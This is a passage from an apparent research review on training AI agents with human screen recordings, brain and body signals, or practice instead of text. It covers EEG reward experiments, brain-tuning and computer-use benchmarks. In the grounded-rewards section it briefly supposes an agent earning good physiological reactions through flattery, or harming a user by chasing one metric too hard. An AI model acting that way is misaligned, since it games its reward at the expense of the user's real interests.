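That would help with problems that can be split into separate parts. But some mistakes come from the plan itself, such as an assumption that turns out to be wrong days later. Recordings of short puzzles contain no examples of someone discovering such a mistake.

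Both methods are proposals without experiments. Donoso describes them as high-level frameworks and doesn't claim that existing brain datasets are large enough to make them work. Other researchers have used brain signals to train narrower systems, such as models that recognise images.

### When brain data would be worth the cost

Donoso considers brain data worth using when they cost less than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour can't reveal. This rule comes from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer. The review's first condition is stricter than Donoso's because it requires more bits of information per dollar, so a cheap headset fails if its recordings contain very little information.

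The review compares the information rates of human behaviour and of systems that decode brain signals. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of other behaviour at about 10. Decoding systems have reached 13.3 bits a second for speech with implanted electrodes, 7.0 for text with fMRI, 1.3 for spelling with EEG and less than 0.1 with near-infrared sensing. EEG reached 16.9 when it relied on the brain's response to flickering images, but the review considers this less relevant to training AI.

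Brain data are far from meeting the first condition, by a rough calculation. At 10 bits a second and $10 an hour, behaviour provides 3,600 bits per dollar. At the University of Georgia's prices, fMRI provides about 48 and EEG about 45, before any payment to the participant.

These figures measure how fast people can deliberately send a message, not how much a recording reveals about their doubts. They also overstate the cost for a developer who already pays people to rate answers and would have to pay extra only for the headset. If the headset added $1 an hour and worked as well as laboratory equipment, EEG would provide about 4,700 bits per dollar, more than behaviour. RLHB with EEG is therefore the most financially plausible of these proposals.

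Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, work out the condition mathematically. In their model, a program first learns which features of an input, such as an image, the brain responds to. It then learns a task from labelled examples, with a penalty for relying on other features. A developer with a large budget should buy some brain data only if F is greater than 1:

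F = (c_T / c_B) × ((d − k) / d) × (σ² / δ)

- c_T is the cost of one labelled example, and c_B is the cost of one brain recording.
- d is the number of features in the input, and k is the number of dimensions in the brain activity that the device measures.
- σ² is the amount of noise in the labels.
- δ, which must be positive, measures how hard it is to use the brain data. It depends on noise and on how well the brain activity matches the task.

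For example, if k is a tenth of d and σ² is ten times δ, then F is 9 × c_T / c_B, so brain data are worth buying only if one recording costs less than nine labels.

Lewis and colleagues also simulated fMRI, using assumptions that favoured brain data. When a recording cost 20 times as much as a label, the best plan was to buy no recordings. An hour in Georgia's scanner costs more than 50 times as much as an hour of labelling at $10, so by this result fMRI is not currently worth buying if an hour of each produces the same number of examples. Even when brain data were worth buying, the best amount to buy levelled off as the budget grew.

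In this model, brain data are useful because they show which features a program can ignore. That is a more modest benefit than revealing the hidden values and doubts that Donoso hopes to find. The model is also linear, unlike real brains and AI systems.

The formula assumes that developers can buy labels. As labels become more expensive, F rises without limit, which leads back to the second condition. The best candidates for brain data are things that people can't easily label or explain. In a 2024 review, Mineault and colleagues suggest moral judgements, split-second reactions while driving, and whether someone's intentions match their behaviour.

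Existing datasets are poorly suited to this. In their 2026 paper, Mineault and colleagues found that the large ones mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. They propose recording about 500 hours of data on neglected abilities as a first milestone. At Georgia's prices, the scanning would cost about $260,000, which is very little for a large AI company. But the 500-hour figure comes from datasets that neuroscientists have found useful, and nobody knows whether it is enough to improve a model. The proposal is a good reason to run a test, but not yet to collect brain data on a large scale.

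### Who is collecting these signals

Several companies want to use brain data to build better AI. In *Aligned Machines*, the German company Zander Labs calls human cognition AI's "missing training modality". It makes EEG equipment for recording people during everyday tasks, and software that estimates mental states from the signals. It offers the results to AI developers as reward signals and as a way to evaluate models.

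Encord, which supplies training data to robotics companies, is trying out this equipment in a warehouse in San Leandro, California. A worker removes blocks from a Jenga tower while a headset films what he sees and records his EEG. The aim is to mark moments of error, intention and surprise. *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Encord plans to test the data on its customers' robot models before deciding whether to collect more. Testing first is the right approach because the value of these labels is still unknown.

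Encord also records forearm muscle activity, which helps it estimate the position of a hand that the camera can't see clearly. Its brain labels will have to compete with written ones. Habertürk's *Beyin dalgalarıyla robot eğitimi!* estimates that detailed descriptions, such as "the right hand is tightening the bolt", make egocentric video about 100 times as valuable for 20 times the cost.

Netholabs plans to train very large models on detailed recordings of brain activity and behaviour, to build AI that learns from less data and robots that move more skilfully. It describes its subjects as "living systems", which could include animals as well as people.

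Barcari and colleagues designed their 2024 recording rig to imitate particular people. They argue that chatbots based on real people are superficial because they aren't built from those people's emotional and physical responses. Their suggested uses include personal assistants, dating and recruitment.

Medical companies collect similar signals for a different purpose. Dina (2026) reports in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* that Hemispheric, based in Tel Aviv, has trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 250,000 hours of brain recordings from more than 100,000 people. Patients wear an EEG headset for 15 minutes while doing tasks on a phone, and the model gives doctors measurements related to conditions such as depression and Alzheimer's disease.

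This dataset is 500 times the size of the proposed first milestone, but it averages at most 2.5 hours per person. For training AI, the 2024 review by Mineault and colleagues recommends collecting tens or even hundreds of hours from each of a few people to overcome the noise. A diagnostic tool is meant to detect lasting differences between patients, whereas Donoso's methods require measuring how someone reacted to a particular answer or step.

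Other developers use brain signals to control or adapt a computer. In a January 2026 demonstration by Zander Labs, a system estimated how hard a user was thinking and adjusted the screen to suit. Speech implants recover the words a person is trying to say, which fall in the part of B*(t) that overlaps with A(t). Donoso's argument depends on the part that doesn't overlap, so better speech implants would not by themselves show that he is right.

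## The case for text and practice, and whether human recordings can replace text

All the proposals so far use people as a source of examples or reactions. The opposing view is that a text-first agent can learn most of what it needs by practising. For example, if it can check whether an expense claim went through, it may not need recordings of a thousand employees filing claims.

### Learning from the results of actions

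*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for practice. David Silver helped build AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

They accept that imitating people has made language models competent at a huge range of tasks, but argue that imitation alone probably can't take an agent beyond human level in many important areas, because records of human knowledge don't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies. They also think developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong agent in mathematics, coding and science. Recordings of people at work would ease that shortage, but imitating them would have the same limit as imitating text.

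Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in RLHF. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so an agent gets no reward for a better strategy that the raters fail to recognise. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People overturned such ideas by testing them against the world, and agents would have to do the same.

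Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Few jobs have a program that can check the work this way. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered games and simulations but didn't carry over to open-ended problems, and that human data provided the missing breadth. They think agents can now combine that breadth with reinforcement learning.

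A policy trained by imitation can outperform the people it copies. If a hundred people each get a step right nine times in ten, and their mistakes differ, a policy that always takes the most common action will do better than any of them. But it can't find a method that none of them uses, whereas a policy trained through practice can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. OpenAI built Astra with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so starting from human data evidently doesn't prevent new discoveries.

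Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which does without the human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "no pre-training, no human data". Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Both founders are therefore betting against training agents on text first, as well as against using human recordings.

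### Rewards that come from people

Silver and Sutton still want a great deal of data from people, but they want it to measure the results of an agent's actions. They propose rewards based on those results, which they call "grounded" rewards. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a language tutor's could be the user's exam results. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that this experience includes people.

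A wristband could therefore serve both this plan and Donoso's proposal to train on body signals. Donoso wants to measure how someone reacts while reading an answer, and a flattering answer might produce a good reaction. This plan would use the wristband to measure slower changes, such as a fall in resting heart rate over three months. Such a fall is harder to achieve with flattery, but it takes a long time to measure and can have many causes besides the agent's advice.

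An agent that pursued one such number too hard could harm the user. Silver and Sutton's answer is to adjust the reward itself using the person's feedback, which amounts to solving two problems at once:

choose φ to maximise U(π_φ), where π_φ is the policy that earns the most reward r_φ

Here r_φ is a neural network with parameters φ that combines the measurements into a reward, and U is the user's reported satisfaction. Suppose someone asks to get fitter, and the reward gives most weight to daily steps. The agent urges them to walk further every day until they complain of exhaustion. The program then lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep. In this way, a little human feedback can direct a large amount of practice.

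The same idea could help with the minibar charge in the expense claim, where the accounts system accepts the wrong amount. An agent that works continuously for months might learn from an auditor's query three weeks later. But it would have to connect that query to one £14 item among hundreds of claims, and it would learn sooner from a recording of an employee removing the charge.

### How small mistakes add up

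A cloned policy's first mistake can take it to a screen unlike any in the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability e in the situations people reach, and a task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected extra penalty can then grow as eT², as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) recounts. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that gives up to 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be eT, or about 0.1.

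*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a policy that never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and the policy then loses that step and all the later ones:

expected extra cost = Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1)

For the same 100-step task, this comes to about 4.9. Roughly 90% of attempts contain no mistake, and the rest lose 51 steps on average. For a task twice as long, the eT² limit rises from 10 to 40.

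The number of steps in a task depends on how often the agent acts. FDM-1 predicts an action 30 times a second, so it takes 100 steps in just over three seconds. An agent that looks at one screenshot per action could complete a short office task in 100 steps. Most of FDM-1's steps are easy, because people usually do nothing or keep moving the mouse the same way, but it has many more chances to make a mistake on the same task.

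The standard remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It collects corrections in the situations that the agent itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on recordings of experts.
2. Let the policy attempt the task.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

Suppose an agent attaches the wrong receipt to a claim. If no employee in the recordings made this mistake, the data doesn't show that the next step is to click "remove". With DAgger, an expert supplies that action and the agent learns to recover.

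Asking the expert helps when mistakes are recoverable. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), if an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the damage to μ, the total extra damage grows roughly as eμT instead of eT². In the 100-step example, with μ = 5, it drops from as much as 10 to about 0.5. But some mistakes are permanent, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, asking the expert is no better than plain behaviour cloning.

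Corrections don't always help in practice either. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a block-stacking task on which plain cloning did just as well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that many experiments favour methods like DAgger, but argues that these experiments typically don't separate the effect of corrections from the effect of the loss function. The benefits of corrections may also have causes unrelated to task length.

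Reinforcement learning shares DAgger's main advantage, which is that it trains the agent on situations the agent reaches itself, and it doesn't need an expert on hand. But a score measures only how well the agent did, so the agent has to find the right action by trying things. The Minecraft policy could do that successfully only after training on human video. Compounding error is therefore a good reason to train an agent further after behaviour cloning, but not a reason to skip behaviour cloning.

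### How well text-first agents use computers

Text-first agents have passed the human baseline on the best-known test of computer use. On OSWorld-Verified, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks in a run listed in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* puts the human baseline at 72.4%.

OSWorld has since had two new versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these results for OSWorld 2.1, on the tasks that work without internet access:

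| Model | Developer | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 87.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 79.5% |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new version scores 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

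Partial credit makes these agents look more reliable than they are. The benchmark tracker Steel lists the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, but 41.7% when tasks had to be completely correct. Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so these figures aren't comparable with other companies' results, but the gap between them is still informative. Runs in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* can last up to 500 steps. If every task took 500 steps and any uncorrected mistake caused failure, a 41.7% success rate would mean about one uncorrected mistake every 570 steps.

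*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to find where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common failures included clicking in the wrong place and doing things unrelated to the current goal. Recordings of people might help with the clicking, but text-first agents are improving at it anyway. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

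Agents also still trail people on some long tasks. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports significant gaps between the two on OS-Omni, a benchmark published in November 2026 that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web.

It is hard to compare these agents with models trained mainly on human actions. The *VideoAgentTrek* agent did far worse than Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, but it is an older research model and also started from text. FDM-1 has no public score. The closest comparison is Induction Labs' private test, in which Photon-1 beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. gmagazine reports that Photon-1 also costs about a third as much to run, at $0.11 per million tokens against $0.36. These results are promising for a specialised model, but Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model and far from Google's best.

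The high scores don't prove that practice made human recordings unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI don't break down their training data in these announcements, and companies such as Mercor have been paying people to record their screens. Silver and Sutton say that models first learned to use tools largely from human examples, and that feedback from running code became more important later.

### Which systems start from a language model

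Most systems described as learning from human behaviour began with text. GLADOS-1, a computer-using agent trained on crowd-sourced recordings, is another example. Chakra Labs writes in *Introducing GLADOS-1* that it started from UI-TARS, an existing agent built from a model trained on text and images.

| System | Recordings of people | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| *VideoAgentTrek* agent | Screen tutorials | Model trained on text and images |
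| GLADOS-1 | Crowd-sourced computer use | UI-TARS-7B |
| p(doom)'s action labeller | Mac screen recordings | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images |
| Centaur | Choices in experiments | Llama 3.1 70B, a language model |
| Most vision-language-action models | Egocentric video, in some cases | Model trained on text and images |
| OpenAI's Minecraft policy | Gameplay video | No language model |
| FDM-1 | Screen video | No language model, but the data include transcripts |
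| Photon-1 | Screen video | No language model |

All three systems that start without a language model learn from video of screens, the only kind of recording in the table available in close to the necessary quantity. Centaur's dataset, for example, has 254 million tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 13 million parameters from scratch, whereas Centaur has 70 billion.

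### Taking out the language pretraining

Photon-1 provides the most direct evidence that screen video can partly replace text. It beat the language model Ling-flash-2.0 at billiards, although Ling-flash-2.0 had learned from 20 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as Photon-1's 552 billion. On a set of 20,000 tournament checkers games, Photon-1 also beat both Ling-flash-2.0 and a version of itself without video pretraining at predicting the board and choosing good moves.

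So a model can learn something general from screens that a much larger amount of text doesn't teach as well. But billiards and checkers suit a model that learned to predict images, and neither involves understanding a written request. At billiards, the language model also beat the version with no pretraining, which suggests that text gives some help in predicting where a ball will roll.

Standard Intelligence's driving test can't show whether text would have helped more than video, because neither version it compared started from a language model. FDM-1's training data does include transcripts, which contain roughly four times as many tokens as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Standard Intelligence says the transcripts are mainly there to ground the model in language and prepare it to follow instructions later.

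Keystrokes also contain language, since a policy that predicts what someone will type is predicting text one letter at a time, but they don't contain much of it. If the people in Standard Intelligence's 11 million hours of video type ten words a minute on average, they produce 6.6 billion words, or about 8 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the text that leading language models train on. The videos also show many pages of text, but FDM-1's policy learns from that text only as far as it helps predict actions.

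Photon-1 learned to use a chatbot to make up for its lack of knowledge. Its practice environment included a copy of ChatGPT, and during reinforcement learning it began prompting it to draft documents and answer factual questions, as an office worker might. This could be a practical design, with one model operating the computer and another supplying the knowledge. It would still depend on text, because the chatbot learned from text.

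A clean test of whether recordings can replace text would compare two agents of the same design, one starting from a text-trained model and one from scratch. Both would train on the same screen recordings, get the same amount of practice and then attempt the same office work. The published results for FDM-1 and Photon-1 include no such comparison. Until someone runs one, the evidence favours adding recordings to text rather than replacing it. Gobet's tests on new experiments also support this, since larger text-trained models usually did better in them.

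### Tasks that don't wait

Standard Intelligence replies that text-first agents can't do some kinds of work at all. In February 2026, it listed long tasks, scrolling, 3D modelling and gameplay.

The point about long tasks is out of date. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering tasks for days. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes in OpenAI's coding tool and search its earlier work when it runs out of space. Neither involves watching hours of video, but many long jobs don't require that.

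Speed is a better objection. Standard Intelligence's system takes 11 milliseconds to capture the screen and return an action. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an average OSWorld 2.0 task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Astra used all 500 steps allowed, each would take nearly five seconds on average, and a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 40 metres in that time.

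Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra can fill in forms and move around web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). Both can be true, because a person filling in a long form spends most of the time reading and typing, while an agent can enter a whole paragraph in one step. A web form also doesn't change while the agent is thinking. But OpenAI's evidence of superhuman speed comes from selected demonstrations, and Fortune describes the one reporters saw as staged.

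Racing games do change while an agent is thinking. sdan describes an agent called Archon, in which GPT-5 decides what to do and a small fine-tuned model carries out the clicks and keystrokes. Archon could steer around the track but lost the race because it reacted too slowly. GPT-5 is now several generations old and newer models are faster, but a model that reasons at length before each action will probably remain too slow for steering, even if it scores well on office tasks.

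Newer results on games and robots don't settle this. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out unfamiliar environments. It matched or beat the human baseline on most levels, but that baseline counts actions rather than time taken. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The improvement is striking for a general model, but a simulator can pause between actions, which a real robot often can't do when it is holding something like a glass.

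Some computer tasks require continuous movement only because people do them with a mouse. FDM-1 makes a gear in Blender by dragging faces of a shape, but an agent can write a short program that specifies the number of teeth and the radius. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 builds 3D worlds, hardware components and animations in code, and OpenAI reports 95.9% for Astra on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. Silver and Sutton expected this, and distinguish "human-friendly" actions such as clicks from "machine-friendly" ones such as running code. Where software can be controlled either way, an agent has little reason to learn human mouse movements.

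That leaves driving, fast games, robot control and software that can only be operated through its screen. The case for recordings is strongest here, because a model trained on them can act without first writing out its reasoning. It could also work under a text-first model that sets the goals, as Archon's small model does. For example, the text-first model would choose a parking space while the model trained on recordings steered.

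## Do brain and body signals add anything to what actions show?

Donoso's case for brain data holds only if brain recordings contain useful information that people's actions don't. The direct test is to train one model on people's actions and another on the same actions plus their brain signals, then see whether the second does better. Researchers have mostly run easier experiments. Some turn a brain signal into a reward for an agent, and others fine-tune a model to predict brain activity and test whether it also gets better at something useful.

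### From scalp voltage to reward

An error-related potential is much smaller than the rest of the brain's electrical activity, so a person looking at the EEG can't reliably pick one out. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a decoder, a neural network that learns to recognise it. Their method has three steps:

1. Take EEG from people watching a robot that sometimes does the wrong thing. Cut out the piece that follows each action and label it "mistake" or "no mistake".
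2. Train the decoder on these pieces. For a new piece of EEG, it outputs p, the probability that the person saw a mistake.
3. While the robot practises, turn p into a reward and add it to the reward for the task.

The formula for the third step is:

reward = r + α × (0.5 − p)

Here r is the task reward and α sets the weight of the EEG. In this experiment, r only rewarded success and penalised collisions, so a robot that had never succeeded learned little from it. The EEG term gives the robot feedback at every step. If α is 0.3, an action with a 90% chance of being a mistake, according to the decoder, lowers the reward by 0.12, and one with a 10% chance raises it by 0.12. At 50%, the decoder's output doesn't favour either answer, so the reward doesn't change.

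A decoder can be fairly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions and the decoder is right 80% of the time. The decoder catches 8 of the mistakes but also flags 18 good actions. The robot can still learn, because the decoder is four times as likely to flag a mistake as a good action, but it needs many examples to tell the two apart.

### A simulated arm and replayed EEG

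Kim, Shin and Jang tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object past obstacles. They trained it for 250,000 steps with different weights on the EEG signal.

| Weight of the EEG signal (α) | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No EEG | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
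| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations, and they are very large. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so with an average of 0.37 the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.37 × 0.63), or 0.48. The actual figure of 0.45 is close to that limit, so in most tests the arm must have succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

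Whether 0.37 is really better than 0.22 depends on n, the number of independent results behind each average. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, is:

√((0.38² + 0.45²) / n) = 0.59 / √n

With five results per row, the standard error of the difference would be 0.26, well above the observed difference of 0.15. It would take about 60 results per row for the difference to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking it seriously. Kim and colleagues don't state how many results each row had. They also singled out the weight of 0.3 because it did best of the five, which favours a lucky result. The table is consistent with a useful gain from EEG or no gain, and the drop at a weight of 0.5 is no more certain.

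The learning curves provide some further support. At a weight of 0.3, the arm learned faster than it did without EEG for nearly all of the 12 people whose recordings the researchers used. But their conclusion that small and moderate weights reduce collisions doesn't match the table, where collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2 and barely changed at 0.3.

An earlier experiment by the same group gave a clearer result. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (July 2025), Kim, Shin and Lee reported that a robot arm had a late-training success rate of 0.39 with EEG and 0.00 without it. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. A third version, which used a hand-designed reward to keep the arm near a good path, reached 0.54.

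The two experiments gave conflicting results on how much weight to give the signal. In July, the best weight was 0.7, the highest the group tried, whereas in November a weight of 0.5 gave a lower average than no EEG. The July reward was 1 − p, which is never negative, so the weights aren't directly comparable. Kim's December 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, contains the same experiment and results table as the July paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the July results.

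The group replayed a public EEG dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot, rather than recording new EEG. Most of the July decoders identified mistakes with 70% to 90% accuracy. The 12 people never saw the simulated arm, and neither paper explains how the researchers matched an old recording to a new action. If their software first judged whether the action was a mistake and then picked a suitable recording, the useful information came from the software and the EEG only added noise. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the recordings could contain any information about the arm's mistakes.

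These experiments test how well an agent copes with a noisy reward. They can't show that brain signals supply information that is otherwise missing. Neither paper compares EEG with a person pressing a button when the arm makes a mistake. In July, the hand-designed reward, which needs no person, had the higher average.

### Blood flow and agent performance

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) had 25 people wear a near-infrared headband while watching or controlling three agents: a robot that places a block, a lunar lander and a Flappy Bird player. They then trained classifiers to estimate how well the agent was doing from the blood-oxygen readings.

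With two categories, good and poor, the average F1 score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With three categories, it was 0.46, compared with 0.33 for guessing. These classifiers had trained on other data from the same people. On new people, the two-category scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised them only to between 0.52 and 0.57.

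Even the scores on familiar people may be too high. Each sample covered roughly five to seven seconds, and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring samples shared most of their data. If the researchers split the samples at random, they tested the classifiers on nearly the same data they had used to train them.

The experiment only decoded these signals, and no agent learned from them. It also didn't collect the obvious alternative, viewers' ratings of the agent as they watched. When people controlled the agent themselves, their key presses already recorded what they thought it should do. Santaniello and colleagues mention earlier systems that learned from facial expressions and gestures, which a camera can capture without a headband.

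### Satisfaction with an image

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to steer a trained model without changing its parameters. Ten people each judged 130 generated images by pressing "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" while wearing a 64-channel cap. The best decoder predicted their choices with 80.68% accuracy.

In a second test with five people, the system decoded a viewer's EEG after each image. If the decoder classified the viewer as unsatisfied, a model that processes text and images identified problems in the image and rewrote the prompt, for up to five rounds. The share of images people said they were satisfied with rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% for Stable Diffusion XL.

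These gains are large, but they are measured against the first image. Zhang and colleagues didn't test five rounds of rewriting without EEG, which might have worked just as well. The system used the EEG only to decide whether to try again, and the other model had to identify what was wrong by itself. The results are also inconsistent, since an appendix puts the success rate of the best generators at 70% to 75%, but the main table has three above 90%.

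For anyone who can press a button, the button is better. The decoder used EEG from the two seconds that ended just before each press, so it was predicting a judgement that the person was about to give anyway. For a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers and errors, a decoder that is right with probability q provides this much information:

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

At 80.68% accuracy, an EEG reading provides about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable button press, so it would take more than three independent readings to match one press.

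Zhang and colleagues designed the system for people who can't press a button, such as those with advanced motor neurone disease, although all ten people who supplied the training data were healthy. Helping such people is a good reason to build it, but using EEG to replace an action they can't perform doesn't show that EEG reveals anything they wouldn't have reported if they could.

Part of the signal may come from eye movements rather than the brain. Accuracy fell most, to 75.88%, when the researchers removed the electrodes at the front of the head. They attribute this to brain regions involved in judgement, but electrodes there also pick up eye movements, and the researchers don't describe removing those from the data. If people look around a disappointing image differently, an eye tracker could detect some of the same information more cheaply.

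### Fine-tuning a model to predict brain activity

Researchers can also use brain recordings to change how a model represents language, a method called brain-tuning. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned the text model BERT on MEG and fMRI recordings, which made it better at predicting brain activity. This is useful for neuroscience, but a developer would want to know whether the model also got better at language.

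Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tested this with models that process spoken language. Eight people had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in a scanner that took an image every two seconds. The researchers added a layer to each speech model that predicts a person's scan from the sound they had just heard. They trained it to minimise the squared error:

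loss = (1/V) × Σ (predicted activity − measured activity)²

The sum runs over V voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures separately. Each person had between 30,000 and 50,000 usable voxels. After this training, the researchers used six other tasks to test what the speech model had learned.

Two of the three kinds of model became about 30% better at predicting new scans of the brain's language regions. All three improved on five of the six tasks, including recognising words and matching a spoken request to the right action. On the sixth, recognising emotion, one improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

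The researchers ran several controls to check where the gains came from:

- Training on scans that belonged to other parts of the stories made the models worse, so the match between sound and scan matters.
- Extra training on the sound of the stories, without scans, made almost no difference.
- Predicting the internal activity of a larger speech model helped less than predicting scans on most tasks.
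- Predicting the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model trained on text, worked slightly better than predicting scans on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most.

The Llama 2 result matters most for deciding whether to buy brain data. It suggests that the speech models did learn something about language from the scans, but that a text-trained model can provide at least as much of that knowledge on those tasks. At the University of Georgia's rates, 6.4 hours of scanning costs about $3,400 per person, while Llama 2 is free to download.

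It is also debatable how far these two tasks test meaning. In one, the model identifies which speech sounds occur in a clip, and in the other it tells apart three types of sentence that differ in the sounds they cover. Moussa and colleagues treat them as tests of meaning because learning from text models improved performance on them. The gains from brain-tuning shrank as the speech models got larger, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use it to improve a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

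More data helped, however. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained a single model on brain scans of three people who had each listened for about 16 hours. The model needed only a fifth as much data from new people to predict their scans as well as the original model did. With all the data, its predictions were up to 50% better.

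Its gains on language tasks were less impressive. As the researchers added scans, performance on the two tasks they tested caught up with that of a model tuned on Llama 2, but didn't pass it. The gains were still rising at 48 hours of scanning, so a larger dataset might beat that model. At Georgia's prices, those 48 hours would cost about $25,000.

Brain-tuning may also work for text models. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the brain activity of bilingual readers. Their slides about the work list improvements on seven of nine English tasks for a model trained on one language, and on eight of nine for a multilingual one. If each task were equally likely to improve or worsen by chance, seven or more would improve 9% of the time, and eight or more 2% of the time. The multilingual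 result is therefore harder to attribute to chance, but a count doesn't show whether the gains are large enough to matter.

A shorter version of the work, *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models* by Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), found that the gains carried over to a language not used in the tuning. This makes it less likely that the models merely adapted to the texts people read in the scanner. Researchers could next test the same models with an equal amount of cheaper data from the same readers, such as their eye movements or their answers to questions about the text.

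What a model learns from one kind of brain recording can also help with another. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) describes models that became better at predicting voltages from implanted electrodes after training on fMRI scans. The models must have learned something about how brains respond to language, not just patterns specific to the scanner. But better prediction of brain activity is useful to a developer only if it also improves what the model can do.

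### Word meanings from text, behaviour and brains

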